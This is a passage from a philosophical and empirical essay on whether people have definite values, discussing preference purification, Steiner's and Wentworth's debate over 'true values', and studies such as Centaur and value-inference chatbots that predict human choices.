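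Infante and colleagues would not object to purification if economists presented it as a simplification. A doctor might need to make a patient's inconsistent answers fit a tidy model before she can use the model, and she could do this without claiming to have discovered the patient's real preferences. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. We could likewise read the estimate that Jane would take fruit 70% of the time as a convenient summary of her behaviour under stated assumptions.

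In *On the Econ within* (2016), Hausman replied that there may be good evidence for purified preferences without any inner agent. His example is a version of Joe who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets do, so we can say he prefers fruit, whatever he takes from the counter. This fits Hausman's view of preferences as a person's overall comparisons of her options. *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) defends that view and rejects the theory that choices reveal preferences.

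Infante and colleagues answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regret may depend on his surroundings as much as his choices do. In front of the mirror he regrets the cake, but if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Hausman has to treat the Joe at the mirror as the one who reasons correctly, and they think this brings back the inner rational agent.

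Which side is right depends on whether Joe's regrets are consistent. If he regrets cake at the mirror, at the counter and the following week, and never regrets fruit, Hausman's conclusion is reasonable and needs only ordinary evidence about what Joe says and feels. If his regrets change with his surroundings, we have no good reason to prefer one set to the other. We can't tell from Jane's desserts which case she resembles, but we might be able to after a few conversations with her.

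Infante and colleagues claim that there is no general reason to expect people to have such preferences, not merely that the preferences are hard to find. This goes beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which leaves open whether Jane has a hidden preference. If Infante and colleagues are right, there may be no fact about whether she prefers cake or fruit outside a particular situation, and even a complete understanding of her brain wouldn't reveal one.

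But it doesn't follow that Jane has no values. Infante and colleagues describe Joe as caring about his health, his appearance and life's small pleasures, and as consistently saying so. He also values both keeping his resolutions and being spontaneous, but he doesn't weigh these things the same way in every situation. So their argument counts against a complete ranking of his options, but they assume that several things matter to him.

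One supporter of purification suggested to Infante and colleagues that Joe himself could say which situation best represents his true self. They replied that his idea of his true self probably depends on the situation too. They may be right, but we could check by asking him several times, at the mirror and in the cafeteria.

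## Is there one right model of what a person values?

To rely on Joe's answer about which situation reflects his true self, we would first have to decide that what he says counts for more than his reaching for the cake. Charlie Steiner's five-essay series *Reducing Goodhart* argues that nobody can work out what a person values without making choices like this, and that no single way of making them is privileged. He concludes that people have no "True Values", meaning a single set of values that a person has before anyone interprets them.

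One choice on Steiner's list is what counts as the person. Ann's craving for caffeine comes partly from changes that caffeine has made in her brain, so an observer could treat it as part of Ann or as something that happens to her. The observer must also decide which circumstances to study, since Ann may want different things at seven on a weekday than on holiday. He then needs a method for inferring what she wants from what he observes, and a way to settle conflicts when she says one thing at breakfast and another at night.

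Finally, he has to extend the result to new situations. Suppose someone invents a pill that gives a full night's rest in one hour. If Ann goes to bed early only for her health, she should take it, but perhaps not if she also likes lying in the quiet. Her choices so far fit both accounts because the rest and the quiet have always come together.

Steiner says that our values are not "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls" (Fortran is an old programming language), and that human bodies behave like agents only within a narrow range of temperatures and pressures. He also compares the search for someone's true values to a search for the true fraction for π. 3 is easy to remember, 22/7 is closer, and 355/113 is closer still. The best choice depends on how much accuracy we want, and describing a person's values involves far more trade-offs.

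Steiner thinks the models approximate Ann, a physical system, and that her values are only a part of each model. On that view, her values are more like the denominators 1, 7 and 113 than like π. Each fraction has a denominator, but π doesn't, because no fraction equals it exactly. The comparison would count against Steiner if Ann's values were like π. All three fractions approximate one definite number, so we can say exactly how wrong each of them is. In the same way, Ann would have true values, and the models would be rough descriptions of them.

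### Preferences that predict well for their size

Steiner thinks some accounts of a person are better than others. He calls a preference "competent" if treating someone as an agent with that preference makes them much easier to predict across many situations, especially the ones they are likely to face. His example is preferring two bananas to one. This preference would be incompetent, however sincerely someone stated it, if their answer depended on which arguments about bananas they had heard first or on the wording of the question, and if the preference didn't help to explain their other preferences.

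He suggests that one way to score a model is the number of bits it saves in predicting someone, minus the number needed to state it. Ann's sister found that "she prefers tea" saved 531 bits. If that rule takes 30 bits to state, its score is 501.

A rule that doesn't mention wanting, such as the one about the kettle, might still score best. So Steiner considers only "agent-shaped" models, which describe a person as wanting things and acting to get them, though he admits that he can't yet define "agent-shaped" properly. He also wants the models to include ordinary human limits. Some sequence of hand movements would presumably lead to a cure for cancer, and no law of physics prevents Ann from making it. If a model included that sequence among her options, the fact that she doesn't make it would imply that she prefers people to have cancer.

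Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is useful within certain limits, and nobody expects it to describe everything. He thinks we have many small laws like this about a person but no complete theory of what she wants.

Steiner considers a possible problem with this, which is that if a man only ever gets one banana, a model in which he wants two except when he gets one might seem to predict best. Steiner answers that even if the man had never had two bananas, he could still have a competent preference for two, if that preference helped explain how he reacted to getting one. This matters because people often fail to get what they want, and a record of what they end up with would not show that.

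A more competent preference isn't always a more important one. Someone may care deeply about a value she is still unsure how to apply, while her preferences about bananas are perfectly consistent. But Steiner doubts that a preference can be very important if it is almost useless for predicting what the person who has it will do.

### Dancing and sugar

When Steiner says he likes dancing, he has in mind a model in which his day consists of activities, such as taking the bus or playing computer games. He also says he likes the taste of sugar, but there the model consists of brief sensations, such as stretching his back or touching sandpaper. Each model can be useful, but we can't use either to work out how much sugar is worth an evening of dancing.

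An observer could easily combine the two badly. Suppose the observer gives ten seconds of sweetness a score of 1 and a three-hour dance a score of 500. Three hours of sweetness would then score 1,080, so the observer would conclude that Steiner should stay at home and eat sugar, which Steiner thinks is obviously wrong.

A more detailed model that covers both dancing and sugar might avoid the mistake, but if we keep adding detail, we end up with a model in which whatever Steiner did is what he wanted, or in which he wants to obey the laws of physics. He doesn't want anyone to model him that way. This is one of his meta-preferences, his term for preferences about how others should work out what he prefers. They include which of his desires he endorses and how he would like to settle conflicts between them.

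Steven Byrnes suggested saying, more simply, that people have many preferences and that these sometimes conflict. His example was the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Most of us like saving lives and dislike killing, and here we can't satisfy both preferences.

Steiner accepted the rephrasing but warned against picturing a few small agents bargaining inside a person. People don't resolve the trolley problem by pulling the lever some of the time in exchange for leaving it alone the rest. He imagines something like ten thousand overlapping models of one person, most of which don't resemble negotiating agents.

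### Asking Ann how to model her

Steiner wants meta-preferences to guide the choice of a model. But an observer has to infer Ann's meta-preferences from what she says and does, which already requires a model of her. In *Goodhart*, the last essay of the series, Steiner acknowledges that this is circular and says he finds it acceptable.

The observer could start with a rough model of Ann, use it to infer how she wants others to model her, revise it, and repeat until the model stops changing. The circularity would do no harm if every sensible starting point led to the same final model.

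But suppose one observer begins by trusting what Ann does. He notices that she ignores people who remind her of her resolutions, and infers that she wants others to judge her by her actions. A second observer begins by trusting what Ann says, and she says that people should take her at her word. Both can repeat the process as often as they like without changing their minds. The first will conclude that she values her tea, and the second that she values being free of caffeine.

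Steiner accepts that the result depends on the starting point. He says some of this dependence is unavoidable, because somebody must first decide to study the values of human beings rather than, for example, those of the evolutionary process that produced them. That decision is harmless, since everyone in the debate agrees with it. The choice between Ann's words and her actions is harder to justify, because the two observers disagree about it.

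### Hard to find, or not there?

A reader of Steiner's first essay objected that his list of choices shows only that values are hard to infer. The reader argued that "no True Values" could mean that no description of a person as an agent fits her perfectly, which is true but not very interesting, since simple models rarely fit anything perfectly. It could also mean that no such description is even close to good enough. That would be interesting, but nothing on Steiner's list rules out a good description. The list only helps explain why we would have trouble finding or defining one.

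Steiner agreed that he needed to state his claim more clearly, and said he was mainly opposing the assumption that people have a utility function against which we can grade an AI system. In the last essay he says that several accounts of what someone values can all be acceptable models of the same physical system, and that even exact knowledge of her brain might allow different conclusions about what she wants. So he thinks there are too many good descriptions, whereas an eliminativist thinks there are none. The reader's objection still has some force, because Steiner hasn't shown that the good descriptions of any real person differ in important ways.

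In another discussion, someone told Steiner that there seems to be a fact about what a person wants overall, even if it is hard to predict, and that we know a lot about it because humans evolved. Steiner replied that we can infer what people want from evolution only if we already know what evolved creatures tend to want, and to know that we must have interpreted some of them. He is right that this inference relies on assumptions, but so does a biologist's inference that an animal is hungry, and we don't usually conclude that there is no fact about its hunger.

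There can be a fact about whether an AI system is aligned with you even if there is no fact about what you want overall, though the same person argued otherwise. If every acceptable model of Ann implies that she doesn't want to be injured, a machine that injures her has acted against her values whichever model we use. We would lack an answer only where those models disagree.

Steiner's example of a meal shows that it can matter in practice whether one model is right. Imagine that you have ten models of your own taste in food. Nine of them give a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the meal's expected rating is

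(9 × 2 + 1 × 1,000) / 10 = 101.8,

and you should order it. To choose instead a meal that all ten models rate at 5, you would have to give the tenth model less than about a 0.3% chance of being right.

If there is no right model, these aren't chances of anything, and we have no obvious reason to take the average. Steiner would give more weight to the low ratings, because he doesn't want to end up ecstatic according to one reasonable model of him while the others give no clear answer. Someone who believes in true values could also refuse the meal, arguing that a model that gives a rating of 1,000 out of 10 is probably broken. But she would have to argue that the tenth model is almost certainly wrong, and Steiner could refuse without making that claim.

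### A robot with a goal built in

Steiner also put his view to John Wentworth, in the discussion of Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth agreed that values don't appear in a description of a person's atoms, and that we can interpret the same body as wanting different things at different levels of abstraction. But he denied that this leaves "human values" without a definite referent.

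Steiner was talking about the models that people apply to Ann, while Wentworth was talking about the model that Ann uses. When Ann says she cares about her health, she means something in her own model of the world. A chemist could describe her body without mentioning health, but this wouldn't make her remark ambiguous, because her own model determines the level at which she is speaking.

Wentworth imagines programming a robot with a model of the world and a utility function. Suppose the robot keeps track of the cups in a kitchen, and its utility is the number of clean ones. A list of the robot's atoms wouldn't include this goal. An engineer might say that one of its circuits "wants" to stay at five volts, and a programmer might find a loop that "wants" to empty a queue of messages. But when Wentworth refers to the utility function he put into the robot, it is clear which of these goals he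 means. He admits that it may be hard to say exactly which physical thing in the robot corresponds to that function.

This is a good reply to one of Steiner's arguments. Steiner appeals to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's rewards. The same result applies to the robot, since someone who only watched it wash cups couldn't rule out that it hates clean cups and plans very badly. But the robot does have a utility function, and we know what it is, so we can't infer from the theorem that a person has no rewards.

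It is less clear that people are like the robot. Wentworth knows what he means by the robot's utility function because he put it there, but nobody put one into Ann. Steiner says that an idealised agent could define its values as whatever its code lists as its values. A human can't do this, so we have to identify Ann's values by their effects on her behaviour, which means deciding what counts as her behaviour.

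Something can be definite without being recorded anywhere. Ann's height isn't written inside her, but it is still a fact about her, even though she is about a centimetre shorter in the evening than in the morning. Her height is a useful idea because every sensible way of measuring it gives nearly the same answer. This isn't true of some supposed preferences. For example, the measures of risk-taking that Bagaïni and colleagues combined hardly agreed with each other.

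We can also compare Ann with the robot by asking whether we could change what she values without changing what she believes. If we made the robot's utility the number of dirty cups, it would still know where the cups were, and would use that knowledge to make them dirty. The rats that suddenly wanted salt were rather like this, because the drugs changed what they wanted from the lever but not what they had learned about it. Honesty is probably different, because to stop Ann valuing it we might also have to change what she thinks about trust, friendship and the kind of person she is. So people may resemble the robot more in their appetites than in what they would call their values.

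Wentworth's argument covers what Ann's values are about, but not how much she cares about each thing. She might know exactly what she means by "health" and "tea" but have no settled view about how to trade one for the other. Wentworth thinks human values probably leave some options unranked, and that we can represent such a person by several complete rankings at once. Health might come above tea in one of Ann's rankings and below it in another, while both come above late films in each. All her rankings would still be about things in her own model of the world.

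### Real like Harry Potter

Wentworth and David Lorell later asked what people refer to when they talk about their own values. They pointed out that people often say things like "I thought I wanted this, but then I tried it and it was pretty dull", as if their values were facts they could be wrong about. They proposed that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about these supposed facts, much as it treats light as evidence about the objects in a room.

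In one example, someone eats a dish called escamoles and enjoys it, which is evidence that he values it. He then learns that escamoles are ant larvae and feels disgusted, which is evidence against his valuing them. Next he hears that they are healthy. This raises his opinion of them without any new reward, because he already thinks he values health. Finally, he reflects that he automatically recoils from putting any insect in his mouth, so his disgust may be only weak evidence about his values.

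Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose he begins by thinking there is a 1 in 2 chance that he has an automatic aversion to insects and, independently, a 1 in 2 chance that he really objects to eating ants. Either would certainly disgust him, and nothing else would. Three of the four equally likely combinations would produce disgust, and he really objects in two of those three, so feeling disgusted raises the chance that he really objects to 2 in 3. If he then becomes certain that he has the automatic aversion, the chance falls back to 1 in 2.

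One critic thought this was a strange way to describe ordinary experience. He said that if you try a dish and dislike it, you have learned about the dish, not your values. And if you stop believing in the cause you lived for as a teenager, your values have changed, and we don't need to suppose that some deeper value stayed the same. His description fits many cases, but it fits less well when someone already knows all about a thing, pursues it for years, and then realises that she had wanted it only because her friends did.

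Even if people reason about their values as facts, those facts might not exist. Wentworth himself gives the example of a program with a fixed assumption that its world is Conway's Game of Life, but whose input comes from his webcam. It would keep estimating the positions of gliders even though there were none in the room.

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell explain what would make human values more than an error of this kind. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. The squirgle exists only on the screen, but a viewer can recognise it from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch she hadn't noticed. Similarly, Harry Potter exists only in books and films, but we can be right or wrong about him.

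Wentworth and Lorell think that a person's values are fictional in the same sense, and that she learns about them from her reward signals, as a viewer learns about a character from a screen. Her values exist to the extent that a single consistent valuation gives a short description of those signals. They say this is an empirical claim, and that if reward signals can't be compressed in this way, the sceptic about values is right.

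This is close to Steiner's test for competent preferences and to Dennett's test for real patterns, because all three depend on whether values allow a shorter description. But Steiner describes a person's behaviour, while Wentworth and Lorell describe signals inside her brain, so the results could differ. If Ann's office has only tea, "she drinks tea" describes her behaviour there perfectly, but her reward signals might show that she hardly likes it.

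Nobody has recorded a person's reward signals for years and tried to compress them, so the claim is untested. It is also unclear which signals to record. If wanting and liking are separate, as Berridge found, a person may have two sets of reward signals that differ, and Wentworth and Lorell would need to specify which one reflects the person's values.

The comparison with fiction also implies that some questions about what Ann values may have no answer, a conclusion Steiner would welcome. If no book or film settles Harry Potter's blood type, for example, nobody can discover it, because there is no answer.

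If half the television screen turned blue, the viewer would blame the television, not the squirgle. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell say, someone who feels a rush from a drug should conclude that the drug is distorting her rewards, not that her values have suddenly changed. Byrnes replies that some people take a drug, say it is wonderful and want more. He thinks a person can see herself either way, depending on how she feels about the idea of herself taking the drug.

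Another reader pointed out that since there is no real squirgle to check, we can just as well treat the blue patch as part of the picture. He thought people disagree about their values in the same way. Some are horrified by the idea of living in a machine that would give them perfect experiences and erase the memory of entering it, while others don't see the problem.

Wentworth answered that even a good model can contain a quantity that no amount of data would fully determine. His example is the temperature of an ideal gas. If the temperature sets how widely the molecules' velocities vary, then even someone who knew every velocity would be slightly uncertain of the temperature. For N molecules, the relative uncertainty is about

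√(2 / 3N).

This is about 12% for 50 molecules, and less than one part in a hundred billion for the roughly 10²² in a large glass of air. Similarly, Wentworth says, two people with similar rewards might reach different conclusions about their values because they started with different assumptions, and no evidence could settle which was right.

This answer brings Wentworth much closer to Steiner. The uncertainty about the gas also shrinks as we add molecules, but more ordinary days wouldn't help someone decide whether she values real friends or only the experience of having them, because both accounts predict the same rewards on those days. Wentworth would say that some uncertainty about her values is permanent, while Steiner would say that both accounts are acceptable models of her.

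Another objection is that values may not depend on rewards as closely as the screen analogy suggests. A reader imagined someone who lost all her reward signals and received a device for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore the old ones, guided by what she still believed she valued. Wentworth replied that this case is unusual, like a company rebuilding a lost database from temporary copies, and that the database is still the normal source of the company's records. His answer is reasonable, but if her values can outlast every signal on the screen, they must be stored at least partly somewhere else.

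### Does reflection lead anywhere?

Byrnes agrees that people's desires shift as they learn and think. But he doubts that their beliefs are getting closer to some fact, which is what saying they are "learning about their values" suggests.

Byrnes (2023), in *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity*, contrasts reflection with mathematics. Someone who accepts certain axioms and everything that follows from them would, with enough time, accept a definite set of statements. Reflection on our desires is messier because it can change the way we reflect. If Ann comes to admire careful argument, she may give less weight to her gut feelings, including those that would have made her suspicious of clever arguments. If she had first come to admire trusting her gut, she might have dismissed those clever arguments. Byrnes thinks she could reach different conclusions depending on the order of events,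 or keep cycling through the same views.

He also expects different people to end up with importantly different values, even if each person's values do become stable. Nearly everyone has the same kinds of inborn drives, but they vary in strength from person to person. Someone who feels compassion strongly and cares little about admiration may resolve a conflict between the two differently from someone with the opposite temperament.

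A quantity that settles down may not have been approaching a value fixed in advance. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After a few hundred draws, the share of red balls barely changes. If the game starts again, the share will probably settle somewhere else, and in the long run every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An onlooker who saw only one game could mistake the result for a true share that the draws had gradually revealed. The share of heads in many tosses of a biased coin also settles down, but near the same value every time.

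If reflection is like tossing the coin, Ann is discovering something that was true of her all along. If it is like the urn, she may have firm values at sixty and feel that she discovered them, although slightly different luck would have given her different ones. Psychologists have found that values usually become more stable as people approach middle age, but we would expect this in either case.

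Wentworth replied that he and Lorell claimed only that people reason as though there were facts about their values, and that whether those facts exist is a separate question. This answers the objection to their account of how people think. But the comparison with television still has a problem, because a viewer doesn't change the squirgle by studying it, whereas Ann is partly creating what she is trying to understand if her reflections change her later rewards.

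Byrnes prefers to define someone's values as roughly what she says they are when asked, unless she is joking or lying. On this definition, values clearly exist, but they tend to be things that sound good, and they may differ a lot from what the person wants. They may also have little influence on what she does. A man can value being a good friend and still be a bad one, though Byrnes would expect him to feel guilty, make excuses or avoid thinking about it. If he did none of these things, Byrnes would say that he didn't have the value. A lack of convergence is no reason to stop caring about things now. Byrnes says that his wish to avoid a future full of torture and slavery is as strong as ever.

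### What could settle the disagreement?

Steiner and Wentworth agree about more than their slogans suggest. Both think that values are missing from a description of atoms, that the idea of wanting helps us predict people, and that more than one account of a person can fit the evidence. They disagree about whether a person's own idea of her values refers to one particular thing. This disagreement is partly about how people would behave and partly about words, because no observation could settle whether to call two equally good accounts two acceptable models or a permanent uncertainty about one set of values.

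Researchers could test Byrnes's doubt by giving people the same arguments about a hard question, such as whether to enter the experience machine, in random orders and keeping the discussions going for months. If the order affected people's answers at first but not later, reflection would look more like the coin. If the groups stayed apart, it would look more like the urn. Group averages could hide an effect, because a change of order could push some people one way and others the opposite way.

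We could build three models of one person, Ann: one from what she says, one from what she does and one from how she feels. We would then find situations where the models conflict, show her what each implies, and ask which describes her. We could ask again on other days and in other words, after somebody had made the best case for each model. If she kept choosing the same one, her meta-preferences would lead to a single model, as Steiner hopes, and Wentworth could fairly say that her idea of her values refers to something definite. If her choice depended on the day or on who had spoken last, the comparison with the robot would fail, at least for that question. She would probably give the same answer every time about whether she cares about her health, but her answer about how much sleep she would give up for a cup of tea might well change.

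## Do computer models that predict people contain their values?

The people building all three models of Ann in that test would have chosen to describe her in terms of what she wants. Researchers can also train a computer program to predict people without building in an explanation of why they act. If the program still came to rely on something that works like a value, we would have good evidence that values are more than a way of describing people.

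A program could predict Ann's choices very well without containing a variable that represents her values. It could predict her morning tea from what she drank last week. After processing her messages, it could also produce the sentence "Ann cares about her health", because people often write such things about each other. Neither would show that its predictions of her drinks, bedtimes and curtains depend on a variable that represents her concern for health. So we have to ask separately whether a program predicts someone's choices, whether it can put her values into words, and whether its predictions use a variable that represents those values.

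### Gambles without a fixed worth

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 problems, each offering two gambles. They trained neural networks to predict what share of people would take each gamble. Some networks had to score each gamble on its own, while the rest could use any feature of the pair.

Fixed scores limit what a network can predict. If V is the score, then

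ln(odds of choosing A over B) = V(A) − V(B).

Suppose that 75% of people take gamble A over gamble B, and 75% take B over gamble C. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the odds of A over C must be 3 times 3, or 9 to 1, and 90% of people should take A over C. A network that processes both gambles together can predict odds that don't multiply this way. With enough data, such networks predicted best.

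This fits Hayden and Niv's doubt that the brain gives each option a number that doesn't depend on the alternatives. But Peterson's networks predicted the choices of groups, and a group can break the rule even if none of its members does. Suppose half the people rank the gambles A, B, C, a quarter B, C, A, and a quarter C, A, B. Then 75% choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, but only 50% choose A over C, even though each person has a fixed ranking.

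Peterson and colleagues also found a simpler model that predicted nearly as well. It has two curves for what money is worth and two for how people treat probabilities, and how much each curve counts depends on which two gambles are being compared. So the best explanation may be that people always want money but assess gambles differently depending on the comparison.

In 2024 Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on Peterson's online data had partly learned how noisy those participants' choices were. Even when one gamble was plainly better, the online participants split their choices more evenly than people in a laboratory did. In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Peterson and colleagues trained networks on more than 90,000 decisions in two-player games, and the networks again predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did.

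### Centaur

Other researchers started with language models, which have already learned from a great deal of text about people. In *Turning Large Language Models into Cognitive Models*, Binz and Schulz (2024) reported that language models trained further on psychology experiments could predict people better than traditional cognitive models could. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) then introduced Centaur, a much larger version, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

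The Psych-101 dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Researchers rewrote each session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw and what she chose. They trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small set of added numbers, equal to 0.15% of its size.

Binz and colleagues used 90% of the participants for training and the rest for testing. For comparison, they fitted 14 cognitive and statistical models designed for particular kinds of task. Centaur predicted the new participants' behaviour better than these models in all but one experiment. It also did well in new experiments.

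| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, which Psych-101 leaves out | 19% | 15% | none |

Each percentage is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to what the person actually did, calculated from the average log-likelihoods that Binz and colleagues report. The tasks differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

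The psychologist Russ Poldrack, who didn't work on Centaur, called it "pretty impressive" in The New York Times' *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*. It is impressive as a demonstration that one program can predict choices in many different tasks.

### Right for the wrong reasons?

The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far, so its predictions can adapt much more freely to each person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually fit cognitive models to each participant and then test them on that person's other choices.

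Some critics think Centaur relies too much on the record of earlier choices. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when they removed the task from its input, but did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a harsher version of this test on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to always output the letter J, or deleted everything except the string of choices. Centaur predicted less well in all three conditions than with the original text. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when it had only the string of choices.

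Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. Its response to their false instruction to always press J is weak evidence for this, because the record that followed showed a participant who hadn't always done so, and a good predictor should have given more weight to the record than to the instruction. Centaur's accurate predictions from bare strings of choices are better evidence. Those strings contain nothing about what the participant could win or lose, so the accuracy can't have come from an estimate of what she wanted from the task.

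A program can also predict each next choice well but fail to behave like a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose Ann drinks tea for 50 days and then coffee for 50 days. The rule "she will have whatever she had yesterday" is right on 98 of the last 99 days, but if the rule makes every choice after the first day, it will choose tea forever. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur in a similar way. One of two options gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 rounds they swapped the odds. When Centaur chose for itself, its switch to the better option was weak, and in some runs it never switched. Llama without the extra training had predicted choices less accurately, but it switched more convincingly.

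Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur by itself on a task about exploring unfamiliar options. It earned about as much as people did and seemed to explore to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues used the same task, which psychologists had designed to study how people explore more when they have more choices left to make, and found that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect. The two teams measured different things, so it's unclear how closely Centaur's exploration resembles ours.

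Others object that Centaur would explain little even if it behaved perfectly. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to reproduce that pattern if trained on such data. Critics told *Science* (2025) that Centaur recalls more digits and responds faster than a human could. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that a model can predict successfully without explaining what it predicts.

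These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a theory of how people think, but they matter less for the question about values. Ann's sister doesn't know how Ann's brain works, and her model of Ann still contains values. A program could also work quite differently from a brain and still use a variable for what Ann cares about.

### What the brain scans add

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal states with brain activity, using fMRI scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in a two-stage task. For every person and brain region, they fitted a formula that predicted activity from Centaur's internal states and tested it on scans they had held back. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's, and much better than the variables of a conventional cognitive model. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, the extra training improved the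 correlation by only 0.007.

Orr and colleagues call the claims about brain alignment "serious overreach". The first result shows that Centaur's states carry information related to participants' brain activity, but that information could be of many kinds. A state that recorded whether the participant had just won, or how surprising the result was, would help to predict activity in several regions without representing anything the participant valued. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) makes a similar objection to inferring human-like structure from behaviour that matches people's.

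Psych-101 is also a poor dataset for finding values, because the experimenters usually set the participants' goals. If everyone is trying to win points, a program can predict their behaviour without representing how their aims differ. Binz and colleagues say the dataset neglects individual differences, and they would like to add information such as age and personality.

One of their experiments shows how a model can use a score that isn't a value. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of known reliability. In one example, the most and least reliable experts liked product A, and all but the most reliable liked product B. Counting the good ratings favours B by 3 to 2. Giving each expert half the weight of the next more reliable one favours A by 1.125 to 0.875, and participants chose A.

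Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to suggest a strategy that would explain people's choices. They then used Centaur to find choices that this strategy got wrong, and ended up with a model that mixes the two ways of scoring. This model fitted about as well as Centaur (71.7 compared with 72.5, where lower is better), and anyone can read it. The score it gives each product reflects how good the experts think the product is, not how much a participant cares about quality or anything else.

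### Can a language model say what someone values?

Centaur doesn't put anyone's values into words, but researchers have tried to do this with other systems. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model predict each person's survey answers from the interview. The predictions matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. However, most of the questions were about attitudes and circumstances, and an interview may reveal many of those answers directly.

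In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried to infer people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people chatted for several weeks with "Day", a chatbot instructed to act as a curious friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. A language model then used the chats to fill in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire for each person, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

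By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. But the researchers had recruited people in their twenties through their own networks, and some of the 13 may have held this view beforehand. Opinions changed most on a different question, whether chatbots can help people understand their own thoughts and feelings. Yun and colleagues also distinguish what participants found convincing from what was accurate.

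The accuracy was modest. The program predicted the exact answer for 30.1% of the items and came within one point, on a six-point scale, for 63.6%. Across whole values, the rank correlation between its scores and people's own was about 0.58. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the one based on their own answers.

Even these figures may overstate the program's ability. Most people rate kindness to their friends highly and power over others much lower, so a program that gave everyone the same typical profile would often be close. Yun and colleagues also report a measure of agreement that corrects for this, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values. For freedom of thought, the program was within one point 75% of the time but scored only 0.01 on this measure. In effect, it predicted that everyone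 values freedom of thought, without detecting who values it more.

Its mistakes are informative too. One man had never talked about national security, so the program concluded that he didn't care about it, though he had rated it 5 out of 6. It rated another man's desire for wealth as low, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. A woman described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the program inferred that avoiding shame was extremely important to her, but she had rated it 3 out of 6 and said she didn't much care what other people thought.

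The questionnaire is sometimes wrong too, since some participants realised that they had misread its questions. But the man who hadn't mentioned national security seemed to accept the program's explanation, and said that he just didn't think about the subject. Given the experiments on choice blindness, we should be careful about treating his agreement as evidence that the program was right. A fluent explanation can change what people say about themselves, and then seem accurate because they agree with it.

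Another part of the study comes closer to testing whether values can contribute to a prediction. The researchers gave a language model only a participant's 19 scores from the questionnaire and had it answer questions about wealth, community and topics the participant had chosen. They then compared this with answers based on random scores. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6, without knowing which scores it was based on.

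| Basis for the answer | Wealth | Community | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's 19 scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |

A summary of someone's values in 19 numbers did nearly as well as weeks of conversation, and replacing the numbers with random ones made the answers much less recognisable. This suggests that such a summary helps a model give recognisable answers to questions it wasn't written for. But the researchers gave the model the values, and the answers were opinions. People may also have been rating the answers' style as well as their content.

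### Looking for a value inside the program

To show that a program uses a value of its own, researchers would have to find that value among the program's internal states and then change it. Binz and colleagues suggest studying Centaur with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate "features", but leave this to future work.

Features of this kind can correspond to recognisable ideas. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives examples such as Rwanda and sadness, and raises the possibility that some features correspond to attitudes, such as goals. But a feature that becomes active whenever a text mentions health represents only the idea of health, not the fact that Ann cares about her health more than her sister does.

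*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) comes closer. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers as people would, and this one calculates its scores from features. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled the features from texts that activated them. One feature responds to ethical matters such as privacy and respect, and tends to be active in answers that people prefer. Changing how much a feature counts will change which answers score well. But the features reflect what people in general like in an answer, not what any one person values.

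In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues showed that a chatbot's internal states contained estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class, and that altering these estimates changed its replies. The same method could be tried with values, although someone's age is much easier to check than how much she cares about honesty.

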